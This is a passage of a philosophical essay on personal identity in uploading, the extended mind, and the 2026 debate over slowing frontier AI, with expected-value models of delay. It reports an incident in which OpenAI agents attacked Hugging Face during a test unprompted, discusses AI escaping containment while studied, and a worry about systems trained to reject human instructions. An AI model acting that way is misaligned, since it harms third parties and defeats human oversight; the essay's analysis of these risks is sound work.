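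Suppose instead that the scanner had destroyed the brain. DigiDave would be exactly the same, and it is hard to see how killing BioDave could turn DigiDave into Dave. Chalmers presents this as an argument for the pessimistic view that destructive uploading is a form of death. The argument is more vivid if the technicians wait an hour after the scan and then offer to kill BioDave painlessly, since he would probably not be reassured that a copy of him existed in the computer.

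An optimist can answer in two main ways. On a *closest-continuer* theory, a person survives as whichever later being most closely continues them, so Dave is BioDave if BioDave exists and DigiDave otherwise. Whether Dave survives as DigiDave would then depend on what happened to someone else. Chalmers prefers the other answer, which treats the copying as a kind of division. Derek Parfit imagined a surgeon putting the two halves of a brain into different bodies, and argued that the original person would have what matters in survival even though neither later person was strictly identical to them. Dave might likewise survive as both BioDave and DigiDave.

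The optimistic argument starts with gradual uploading. Suppose surgeons replace 1 percent of Dave's brain with circuits each month, while he goes on living and talking. Each change is so small that it would be odd to say he died in any particular month. But if he survives every month, he survives all 100 of them, a little over eight years, and by then his whole brain is artificial. Surgeons could instead do the same thing in hours, then in minutes, and finally all at once. If no change in speed makes the difference between life and death, a person survives instant destructive uploading too.

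This is a slippery slope argument. Removing one grain of sand never seems to destroy a heap, but removing enough grains does. Survival might similarly come in degrees, so that Dave dies a little each month. Chalmers replies that the body also replaces its matter over the years, and few people think this gradually kills them. He finds these questions very puzzling and would hesitate before choosing destructive uploading, but he is fairly confident that a person survives gradual uploading. The argument is much stronger for gradual uploading than when it is extended to instant copying, which lacks the intermediate stages that made each step look safe.

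Piccinini is far more sceptical about uploading but makes almost the same distinction. He holds that a mind survives a process only if the process could not leave more than one survivor. Scanning fails this test because it could produce any number of copies, and none would have a better claim than the others to be the original, just as no photocopy is the original page. Gradual replacement passes because it leaves only one survivor. The rule may be too strict, since it counts copies that nobody has made. An early embryo can split into twins, but if it does not split, the possibility does not end its life. The comparison with photocopies is more persuasive, because even a single photocopy is a new sheet of paper.

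Schneider and Corabi object to destructive uploading because the person would vanish from one place and reappear in another without crossing the space between. Chalmers answers that Yale University once moved to New Haven without travelling along the road. They reply that people decide by convention where a university is, whereas a person is a natural object. They also object that gradual uploading includes a dramatic moment when the computer assembles the copy. Chalmers's version has no such moment, because each circuit starts working as soon as it replaces a neuron.

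Philosophers remain divided over whether a person would survive being duplicated or uploaded. A 2009 survey asked 931 of them about teletransportation, in which a machine destroys the body and builds a duplicate from new matter. Of those surveyed, 38 percent accepted or leaned towards the view that the person would survive, and 31 percent thought it would be death. In a 2020 survey about uploading, about 27 percent chose survival and 54 percent chose death.

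Transhumanists usually defend uploading by saying that a person is only a pattern of psychological or physical features. *The personal identity dilemma for transhumanism* argues that, if so, personal survival matters less than people suppose, which weakens the usual reason for wanting to become posthuman. Chalmers similarly suspects that if there are no deep facts about survival, special concern for one's own future has no rational basis, though he finds this concern impossible to give up. Transhumanists could still want posthumans to exist for the sake of the lives those posthumans would lead, but they would no longer be hoping to live forever themselves.

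### Uploading without a scanner

Clowes and Gärtner suggest that people might upload themselves without a scan. Over decades, a person could come to rely on digital systems to remember the past, plan and exercise skills. Those parts of the mind would already be digital, so nobody would have to transfer them. Clowes and Gärtner call this *slow continuous uploading*. Their example is Theseia, who has used such systems all her life. In her old age, the systems fulfil many of her commitments and remind her to send Christmas messages. When her body dies, the systems carry on.

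Clowes and Gärtner compare this with a caterpillar, which largely dissolves inside its chrysalis but is still the same animal when it emerges as a butterfly. They argue that the change may be less abrupt than a scan, but do not claim to have proved that Theseia survives it. Schneider and Corabi doubt that it is less abrupt, because her conscious brain has been at the centre of her mind all along and dies with her body.

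Their argument is stronger. Gradual uploading replaces each part of the brain with something that does the same job, whereas Theseia's systems are additions to a brain that keeps working until it dies. Otto's notebook may hold some of his beliefs while he is alive, but it no longer does once he is dead. Theseia would survive in her software only if it took over her conscious experience as well as her commitments, and the extended mind thesis does not show that it could.

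### What follows without a singularity

The extended mind thesis neither depends on a singularity nor implies one. If Otto's notebook is part of his mind, the same was true of other people with notebooks long before computers existed, and it would remain true if AI never improved again. A tool can also be part of a mind without being able to design a better tool. An intelligence explosion could occur among enhanced humans, and Chalmers worded his later definition to allow for this, but it would require a feedback loop for which the thesis gives no evidence.

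The thesis already has ethical consequences. In 2016 the philosophers Adam Carter and Orestis Palermos argued that if devices can be parts of minds, deliberately damaging such a device can be a personal assault and not just damage to property. How serious the assault is should depend on what the owner loses. Burning Otto's only notebook would destroy much of what he knows. Smashing a phone whose contents are backed up might impair its owner for only an afternoon, which is more like making someone drowsy than giving them amnesia.

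A critic can reply that the extended mind thesis is unnecessary here, because stealing a blind person's cane is worse than stealing an umbrella whether or not the cane is part of the person. This is true of many cases, so lawmakers can write good laws for them before philosophers agree. But the thesis matters where the law protects people in ways it does not protect their possessions, and privacy is the clearest example.

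In 2014 the United States Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to search the phone of someone they have arrested, partly because phones reveal so much about their owners. Warrants are an ordinary protection for private property, whereas international human rights law allows governments no exceptions to freedom of thought. If Otto's notebook contains his beliefs, reading it without permission looks like reading his mind, but it would be extreme to forbid police ever to read a murder suspect's diary. It is more reasonable for the strength of protection to depend on how closely a record is involved in someone's thinking. A private conversation in which a user works out what to believe would then deserve more protection than a list of purchases.

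Company control raises a different problem, because the user may have agreed to it. Clowes and Gärtner note that data profiles held by companies such as Google and Facebook already influence what people see and do. An assistant could influence them more. If a hotel chain paid for the assistant to recommend its rooms, a user who trusted the assistant automatically would feel as if they were remembering a good hotel, not seeing an advertisement. The trust that makes the assistant part of the user's mind would also make the manipulation hard to notice.

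A company can also remove a device. Rita Leggett, an Australian woman with severe epilepsy, had an experimental brain implant that warned her when a seizure was likely, and she came to feel that it was part of her. When the company behind it ran out of money, surgeons removed the implant, although she wanted to keep it. Frederic Gilbert and colleagues, who studied her case, argued in 2023 that such removals might violate human rights. The extended mind thesis suggests that a device's location is not what matters most, so someone like Jones could have a similar complaint if a company shut down the software he uses to remember his day.

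Users would have some protection if they had the right to copy their stored records, move them to another service and receive notice of changes. These rights would protect memories better than reasoning, because a user can download a list of facts but usually can't take the model that interprets them. A right to keep an old model running would be harder to grant, since running it would be expensive and the company might have replaced it to correct a dangerous fault.

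## What each view implies for slowing AI, and for other ethical questions

Lawmakers can protect people who depend on brain implants or memory apps without deciding whether a singularity is coming. That question is harder to avoid when they consider whether companies should slow the development of frontier AI, the most capable current systems, because one of the main reasons for slowing is that AI may soon improve faster than people can control it. In 2026, some of the people who ran these companies began to call for slower development.

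### The proposals of 2026

In June Anthropic said the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier AI. Geo News' *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026) reports that the company wanted any pause to cover several companies and countries at once, under rules they could verify, because rivals would overtake a company that stopped alone. Anthropic compared the problem with nuclear arms control but thought it was harder, since AI training is much easier to hide than a missile silo.

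In July, employees of the leading companies asked the US government, in a short letter called "Pacing the Frontier", to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports more than 1,200 signatures and notes that the letter does not call for a pause. People could therefore sign it whether or not they favored slowing down. According to AFP's *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare* (2026), Amodei signed and Altman did not, though Altman also thought the industry might have to slow down.

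Amodei asked for more in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face during a test, although nobody had told them to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could spread across the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He proposed three steps:

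1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

He did not propose to stop training models. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too simple for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Researchers can learn far more from current models, so he believes an extra year or two of work could greatly reduce the risk.

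In November he outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* lists the law's five parts: risk assessments before companies train or use advanced models, independent tests backed by government power to block unsafe models, evaluators inside the companies, safety thresholds companies must meet before going further, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to develop its successor.

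A fixed wait slows fast progress much more than slow progress. If each generation of models takes a year, a 90-day wait adds about a quarter to that time. If AI cut the time to one month, the same wait would extend it to four months. The wait also sets a minimum time for each cycle of the feedback loop, so by Ord's result growth could never become infinite in finite time. But each generation could still be far more capable than the last, and older models could continue doing research during the wait.

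Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that Anthropic also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks and adopted a 14-day version of the wait for itself. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) notes that smaller experiments continued. On the same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, which would rise as safety methods improved. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that OpenAI would leave the limits to agreement between companies and does not say where the first limit would be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

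### Who opposes the proposals

President Trump resists anything that might hinder the AI industry, which he considers vital to global competition and the American stock market. In September he and six technology executives, including Amodei, Altman and Musk, signed an accord under which internal and outside auditors would assess safety. The accord is voluntary, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

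David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, accuses Anthropic of *regulatory capture*, which here means using regulation to keep out competitors. OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?* reports his claim that Anthropic's lobbyists want the law to cover models trained with 10²⁵ calculations or more, although the leading models use about 100 times as many. A start-up that adapted a mid-sized public model might then have the same duties as Anthropic. Congress could answer this objection by raising the threshold, whatever Anthropic's motives are. Although the European Union already uses 10²⁵ to identify models that may pose systemic risks, a law aimed at an intelligence explosion has little reason to cover models far behind the frontier.

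Other critics think the proposals are too weak. The progressive news site Common Dreams reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September to ban superintelligence and to pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers even Anthropic's standard of safety badly inadequate. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf supports regulation but doubts that the industry should regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was leading the AI race when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down.

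Many opponents also argue that China would carry on if American companies slowed. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, written by researchers, answers that a global pause is feasible because so few firms can make the necessary equipment. For example, only the Dutch company ASML sells the most advanced machines for printing chips. Governments could stop companies from making chips that can train new models and allow chips that only run approved ones. The researchers think such a pause could last a decade or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient.

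That condition is hard to meet. If the computing power needed for a given performance kept halving every nine months, as it has since GPT-2, a project that now needs 200,000 chips would need only about 20 after ten years. A long pause would therefore have to slow research on algorithms as well, which governments would find much harder to monitor than chip factories. The proposal is still a good answer to the claim that nobody could enforce even a short pause.

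In September, Basu (2026) wrote in *Washington's AI paralysis* that agreement on federal rules that year was almost unimaginable. By early December, Congress had passed none of these proposals. Democrats were due to take control of Congress in 2027, but the Associated Press expected them to struggle to legislate as fast as the technology changed.

### A calculation for people now alive

Slowing AI could save lives by giving people time to make superintelligence safer, and it could cost lives by delaying the cures that superintelligence might bring. A simple model shows when a year's delay is worthwhile for people now alive. Let

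- p be the chance of a singularity,
- N the number of people alive,
- d the cut in the risk of extinction that a year's delay would bring if a singularity happens,
- D the deaths that success a year earlier would prevent, and
- c the costs of delay that arise whether or not a singularity happens, such as slower progress in ordinary medicine, measured in equivalent lives.

On average, delay saves pdN lives and costs pD + c, so it is worthwhile if

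pdN > pD + c.

If c is zero, delay makes a difference only if a singularity happens, so p cancels out and delay is worthwhile whenever d is greater than D/N. Someone who thinks a singularity almost certain should then make the same decision as someone who gives it a one-in-a-thousand chance. About 60 million people die each year (D) and about 8.2 billion are alive (N), so if success would have prevented all those deaths, the threshold for d is about 0.7 percentage points.

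When c is above zero, the bar is D/N + c/(pN), which rises as p falls. The table uses the equivalent of one million lives for c, the ordinary costs of a year's delay. This figure is only an illustration, since nobody has measured c.

| Chance of a singularity | Cut in extinction risk needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.76 points |
| 10% | 0.85 points |
| 1% | 1.95 points |
| 0.1% | 12.9 points |
| 0.01% | more than 100 points, so no delay pays |

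Disagreement about the forecast therefore matters little until p reaches about 1 percent, when it starts to matter a great deal. It is also possible that c is negative. If slower development prevented cyberattacks and gave workers time to adjust, and these benefits outweighed the lost medical progress, delay could be worthwhile even without a singularity.

The break-even value of 0.7 points holds if successful AI would save everyone who now dies and give them lives as long as everybody else's. If it would instead give each of them ten more years, while extinction would take 40 years from the average person, the break-even value would be only about 0.2 points. Transhumanists who expect very long lives therefore have more reason to hurry than people who expect only better medicine, but their break-even value is only about four times as high.

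A smaller risk of extinction also makes a delay harder to justify, because the delay has to remove a larger share of that risk. To justify a one-year delay, the year's work has to remove about one-fourteenth of the risk if the risk is 10 percent, but almost three-quarters if it is 1 percent. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton puts the risk at 10 to 20 percent. At that level, a delay would easily be justified if Amodei is right to hope that a year or two could greatly reduce the risk, though neither his hope nor Hinton's estimate is a measurement.

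The same model can be used to estimate how long to wait. Suppose the risk starts at 20 percent and each year of work removes a fifth of the remaining risk. The first year removes 4 percentage points, the eighth removes 0.84, and the ninth removes only 0.67. The ninth year's reduction is too small to justify the delay, so people should wait eight years. If each year removed half the remaining risk, they should wait four years. If each year removed only 2 percent of it, even one year's delay would not be worthwhile.

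### Bostrom on when to build superintelligence

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, gives a more detailed model of this kind. He thinks building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for a fatal disease than like Russian roulette, the comparison some opponents make, because waiting is dangerous too, with about 170,000 people dying every day. He supposes that the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence, and that with it medicine could keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, giving them an average of 1,400 years. Launching it at once would then increase life expectancy if the chance that it killed everyone was below about 97 percent, since 3 percent of 1,400 is roughly 40. If success added only 20 years to the original 40, the limit would be 33 percent.

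These figures compare launching now with never launching, so they do not justify accepting such a risk when waiting could reduce it. When Bostrom allows for waiting, the best delay is usually less than ten years, and it is longest when safety work makes steady but fairly slow progress. The best delay is also longer if people care less about the distant future or value each extra year of life less than the one before. It is usually shorter if life after success would be much better than life now. If the risk is extremely high and safety work hardly reduces it, the best choice in his model is never to launch.

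He also argues that the timing of a pause matters. Researchers can learn much more about a dangerous system once they have it to study, so he expects safety to improve fastest in the first weeks and months after general AI exists. He would often build general AI quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment. The length of the pause should depend on the results of tests on the system. He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

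Two of his assumptions favour speed. One is a constant death rate of one in forty a year. This gives the right average of 40 remaining years, but it is more than three times the present rate, because most people alive are young and will die much later. It therefore makes a short delay look more harmful than it is. In the example where a 20 percent risk falls by a fifth each year, this death rate would justify waiting only three years, while the present rate would justify eight.

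The models also place the danger from AI at launch, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test, before anyone had deployed them for that purpose. If a system can escape while researchers are studying it, reaching general AI quickly and then pausing is much less safe than it appears.

In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström, who defended Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, attacks Bostrom's new paper. He reads it as an argument for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom's conclusion is more conditional, since he recommends delay in many of his cases, but Häggström has reason to worry that readers will mostly remember the 97 percent figure.

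The best launch date differs even among people now alive. Bostrom notes that old, sick or very poor people have more to gain from an early launch than young people with comfortable lives. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who want to survive should accept an even higher risk. An ageing executive could therefore sincerely believe that a launch was worth the risk and be right about his own interests, even though most of the people he exposed to that risk would do better to wait.

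### What changes if future generations count

Extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing. Suppose that F more people would live if humanity survived, and that a year's delay would not change that number. The benefit of delay is then pd(N + F). In 2013 Bostrom used 10¹⁶ as a cautious estimate of how many people could still live on Earth. With that figure and c at zero, the break-even cut in risk falls from 0.7 percentage points to about six in a billion. If p is 0.1 percent and delay has the ordinary costs assumed in the table, a cut of about one in ten million is still enough to break even.

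Bostrom reached a similar conclusion in 2003, when he argued that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. His 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, mentions the earlier work in a footnote but considers only people now alive. In the preface to a forum version, he says he has left an analysis that includes future people for later work that may never appear. His writings therefore support a delay of either a few years or millions of years, depending on whether future people are counted.

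Some philosophers hold that nobody is worse off for never having existed, so extinction is bad mainly for the people it kills. Derek Parfit's *non-identity problem* makes this difficult to accept in full. A policy that polluted the world for centuries would change who met whom and which children they had. Few of the people living later would have existed without the policy, so it would have harmed almost none of them, yet it seems clearly wrong. This is a strong reason to give future people some weight, but it does not show that each possible person should count as much as someone already alive.

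In separate work, Thorstad also questions how much cutting this century's extinction risk would achieve if later centuries stayed dangerous. If humanity faced a 20 percent risk of extinction in every century, it could expect to last only about four more. Cutting this century's risk by one percentage point would then add five years to humanity's expected future. If later centuries were almost free of risk and humanity lasted a million years, the same cut would add 10,000 years. The argument from future generations therefore depends on the danger being temporary. Bostrom thinks a well-designed superintelligence could make it temporary, but that is a prediction about a technology that does not exist.

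### Letting tiny probabilities decide

If F is large enough, almost any chance of preventing extinction outweighs almost any present need. Many philosophers think reasoning that leads to this conclusion must contain a mistake. Yudkowsky illustrated the problem in 2007 with a story he called *Pascal's mugging*. In it, a stranger offers to save a trillion trillion lives by magic in return for someone's wallet. If the chance that he is telling the truth is one in a billion billion, handing over the wallet saves a million lives on average. Hardly anybody would do it, and a person who would could lose everything to strangers making similar false promises.

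A natural solution is to ignore very small chances, but small risks add up. In the eighteenth century the naturalist Buffon suggested ignoring any chance below one in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within the day. If 10,000 projects each had an independent one-in-20,000 chance of destroying humanity, a government that applied Buffon's rule to each project would allow them all, and the total risk would be about 39 percent.

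Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown that any theory must accept at least one of three uncomfortable conclusions. It must sometimes give up a sure benefit, however good, for a minute chance of a vast one, sometimes refuse a vast possible gain to avoid a minute increase in risk, or deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. The objection to Pascal's mugging is therefore a good reason to distrust an argument that depends entirely on a minute probability, but it doesn't prove that expected values are the wrong guide.

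The case for slowing AI need not depend on a tiny probability. If the risk of extinction is 10 percent and a year's delay would remove a tenth of it, the chance that the delay saves humanity is 1 percent, and people insure their houses against less likely events. The problem arises for someone who thinks a singularity extremely improbable but supports delay anyway because F is so large. Delay might give researchers time to prevent a catastrophe, or it might let a less careful developer take the lead, and if each chance is around one in ten million, nobody can tell which is larger. Supporters of delay should therefore first give evidence that it would reduce the risk noticeably. If they can, counting future generations greatly strengthens their case.

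### The decision under each view

Philosophers who expect an intelligence explosion mostly agree that the risk of catastrophe is high enough to matter, but they disagree about how long to delay AI. Yudkowsky and Soares want an indefinite international ban because they think present methods would almost certainly lead to catastrophe, while Bostrom often favours a short pause. Even if all three considered only the interests of people now alive, they could disagree this much because they differ on how large the risk is and how quickly research would reduce it.

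Transhumanists hope to live very long lives, so they have reasons both to develop AI quickly and to avoid extinction. They should therefore accept a delay of a few years if it would greatly reduce the risk of extinction, but should not wait for perfect safety.

Growth sceptics such as Thorstad think p is low, so for them the decision depends mainly on c. They can reject Amodei's first reason, that AI is speeding up its own development, and still accept his second, because agents that break into other companies' computers do harm whether or not they design a successor. That harm is a reason for tighter security and slower release of particular systems, but only a weak reason for a general limit on AI research.

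Critics who deny that machines can be intelligent in the required sense may put p close to zero. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, quoted in Common Dreams, says there is no risk of superintelligence coming and that the danger is the "technofascists" who control the software. On her view, a ban on superintelligence would forbid something nobody can build, but laws against mass surveillance would address something governments already do.

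People who think speculation misdirects ethics may still want slower development, because they expect c to be negative. Sanders, for example, wants a moratorium on data centres as well as a ban on superintelligence, though he also takes the extinction risk seriously. People with this view would judge a slowdown by whether it reduced harm to workers and the public. A slowdown that companies arranged among themselves could fail that test by keeping prices high and new competitors out.

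### Moral status, responsibility and research

The views also lead people to ask different questions about AI systems themselves. A being has *moral status* if its interests matter for its own sake. A dog has moral status, but a car does not. The table compares the main concerns about moral status and two other questions. The last column gives an action people could support whatever they expect AI to become.

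| Question | Those who expect an explosion | Transhumanists | Sceptics about growth or machine minds | Critics of speculation | Action they could share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral status | Conscious AI might be numerous and hard to control | Uploads should keep the rights of persons | Growth sceptics can leave it open; Searle denies that programs have minds | Talk of machine rights can hide exploited workers | Do not design products to feign feelings |
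| Responsibility | Prevent disasters that nobody could pay for afterwards | Protect people whose minds depend on a company's AI | Hold designers and users to account | Hold powerful companies to account now | Outside inspection and reports of incidents |
| Research | Control and safe goals | Ageing, enhancement and safety | Measured growth, bias and jobs | Present harms and who benefits | Test whether systems do what people intend |

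Moral status is largely independent of the singularity. Many philosophers think it depends on being able to suffer or enjoy things, and a mouse can suffer without being very intelligent. So an AI could have moral status without an intelligence explosion, and an explosion could produce very intelligent systems that feel nothing. In 2014 Bostrom and Yudkowsky argued that if two beings have the same abilities and the same conscious experience, it makes no moral difference what they are made of. Searle could accept this and still deny that a program ever has such experience.

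In 2023 Chalmers put the chance that the language models of the time were conscious at under 10 percent, but thought one in four was reasonable for more elaborate successors within a decade. If a company ran ten million copies of a model and each had a 1 percent chance of being able to suffer, the expected number of sufferers would be 100,000. A 1 percent chance is too high for this to be a Pascal's mugging. But the copies would probably all be conscious or all not, so the company would face roughly a 1 percent chance of ten million sufferers, not a near-certainty of about 100,000.

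In 2021, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger proposed that governments ban research that aims at artificial consciousness, or knowingly risks it, until 2050, because people might otherwise create suffering on a huge scale. This argument for slowing some AI research does not depend on superintelligence or human extinction, so a growth sceptic could accept it.

Giving rights to machines that feel nothing could also be a serious mistake, because people might lose the power to switch off a dangerous one. Chalmers's sealed virtual world would be a sensible precaution if the system inside were unconscious, but it would imprison a conscious one. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a partisan article, quotes Sacks's worry that a company could train a superintelligence to think of itself as a being with moral status that is free to reject human instructions.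 His worry about control is reasonable, but training a system to claim or deny feelings does not change whether it has them. Such training makes the system's reports worse evidence, so anyone who wants to know whether it has feelings has a reason to oppose it.

Responsibility for harm is harder to assign when nobody chose or foresaw what a system did. The philosopher Andreas Matthias called this a *responsibility gap* in 2004. In the attack on Hugging Face, no OpenAI employee picked the target. But OpenAI trained the agents and ran the test, so it is responsible under Floridi's rule that responsibility belongs to designers and deployers, even though the agents acted on their own. Many legal systems make the owner of a tiger pay for the harm it does, however careful the owner was. Applying the same rule to the most capable AI would avoid long arguments about what its makers could have predicted.

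Liability works only for harm that a company can afford to pay for, and nobody can sue after an extinction. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil suggests charging companies for the disasters they narrowly avoid. If an accident did modest damage but had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a trillion dollars of damage that no insurer could cover, a court could add a billion dollars to what the company owes. Courts would find such chances very hard to estimate, so anyone who takes existential risk seriously has reason to want inspections before an accident as well as lawsuits.

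Research priorities depend more directly on the forecast. Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* mentions bias, transparency and damage to labour markets as problems better supported by evidence than superintelligence. It also argues that the hypothesis helped to move charitable giving from global health to preventing an AI catastrophe. The evaluator GiveWell estimates that good health charities can save a life for roughly $5,000, so a million dollars saves about 200 people. To do as much for people now alive, a million dollars of safety research would have to reduce the risk of extinction by about one in 41 million. If the chance of a singularity were 10 percent, the research would have to reduce the risk of extinction in the event of a singularity by about one in four million.

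No experiment could detect those reductions, even though they sound easy to achieve. A donor to safety research relies on judgement about which projects are useful, whereas a malaria charity can count the children who survive. This does not show that safety research is a worse use of money, but it is a reason to favour research that also improves present systems, because its benefits can be partly measured even if the forecast is wrong.

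### Where people can agree on what to do

Amodei's embedded evaluators have the broadest appeal. People who fear an intelligence explosion want outsiders to notice if AI starts to take over its own development, and growth sceptics should want the same outsiders to check companies' claims about acceleration. Critics of the industry have long asked for access to what it hides. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* cites Boeing as a warning about self-regulation because the company, under pressure to catch up with Airbus, hid the limitations of its 737 Max, and people died. Critics would therefore want the evaluators to answer to a public body and publish their findings, which the voluntary accord cannot guarantee.

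People can also agree to build the means of slowing down before they agree to use them. Developing ways to verify a pause would cost much less than pausing, so c would be small, and even a sceptic who put the chance of a singularity at 1 percent might think it worth doing. A law could then make a slowdown depend on evidence, such as repeated failures in safety tests or a measured r above 1 on a fixed stock of chips. Sceptics would expect the second condition never to be met, so they should expect to lose very little by accepting it. Supporters of an immediate ban would still object that it might be too late to act by the time anyone had measured r.
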